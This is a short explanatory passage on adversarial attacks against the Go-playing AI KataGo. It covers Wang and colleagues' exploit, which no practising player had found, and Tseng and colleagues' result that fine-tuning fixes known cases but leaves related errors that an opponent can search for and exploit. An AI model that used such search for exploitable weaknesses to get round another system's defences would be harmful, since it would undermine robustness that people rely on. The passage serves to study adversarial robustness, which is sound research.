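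Tseng and colleagues measured games won, so their results don't separate errors in KataGo's value estimates from errors in its choice of moves. The results do show that correcting an agent's behaviour in known cases may not correct it in closely related ones. Fine-tuning can also leave errors in states the agent rarely visits, but an opponent can search for these errors and exploit them in every game.

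Many players, including professionals, had practised with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before their attack.
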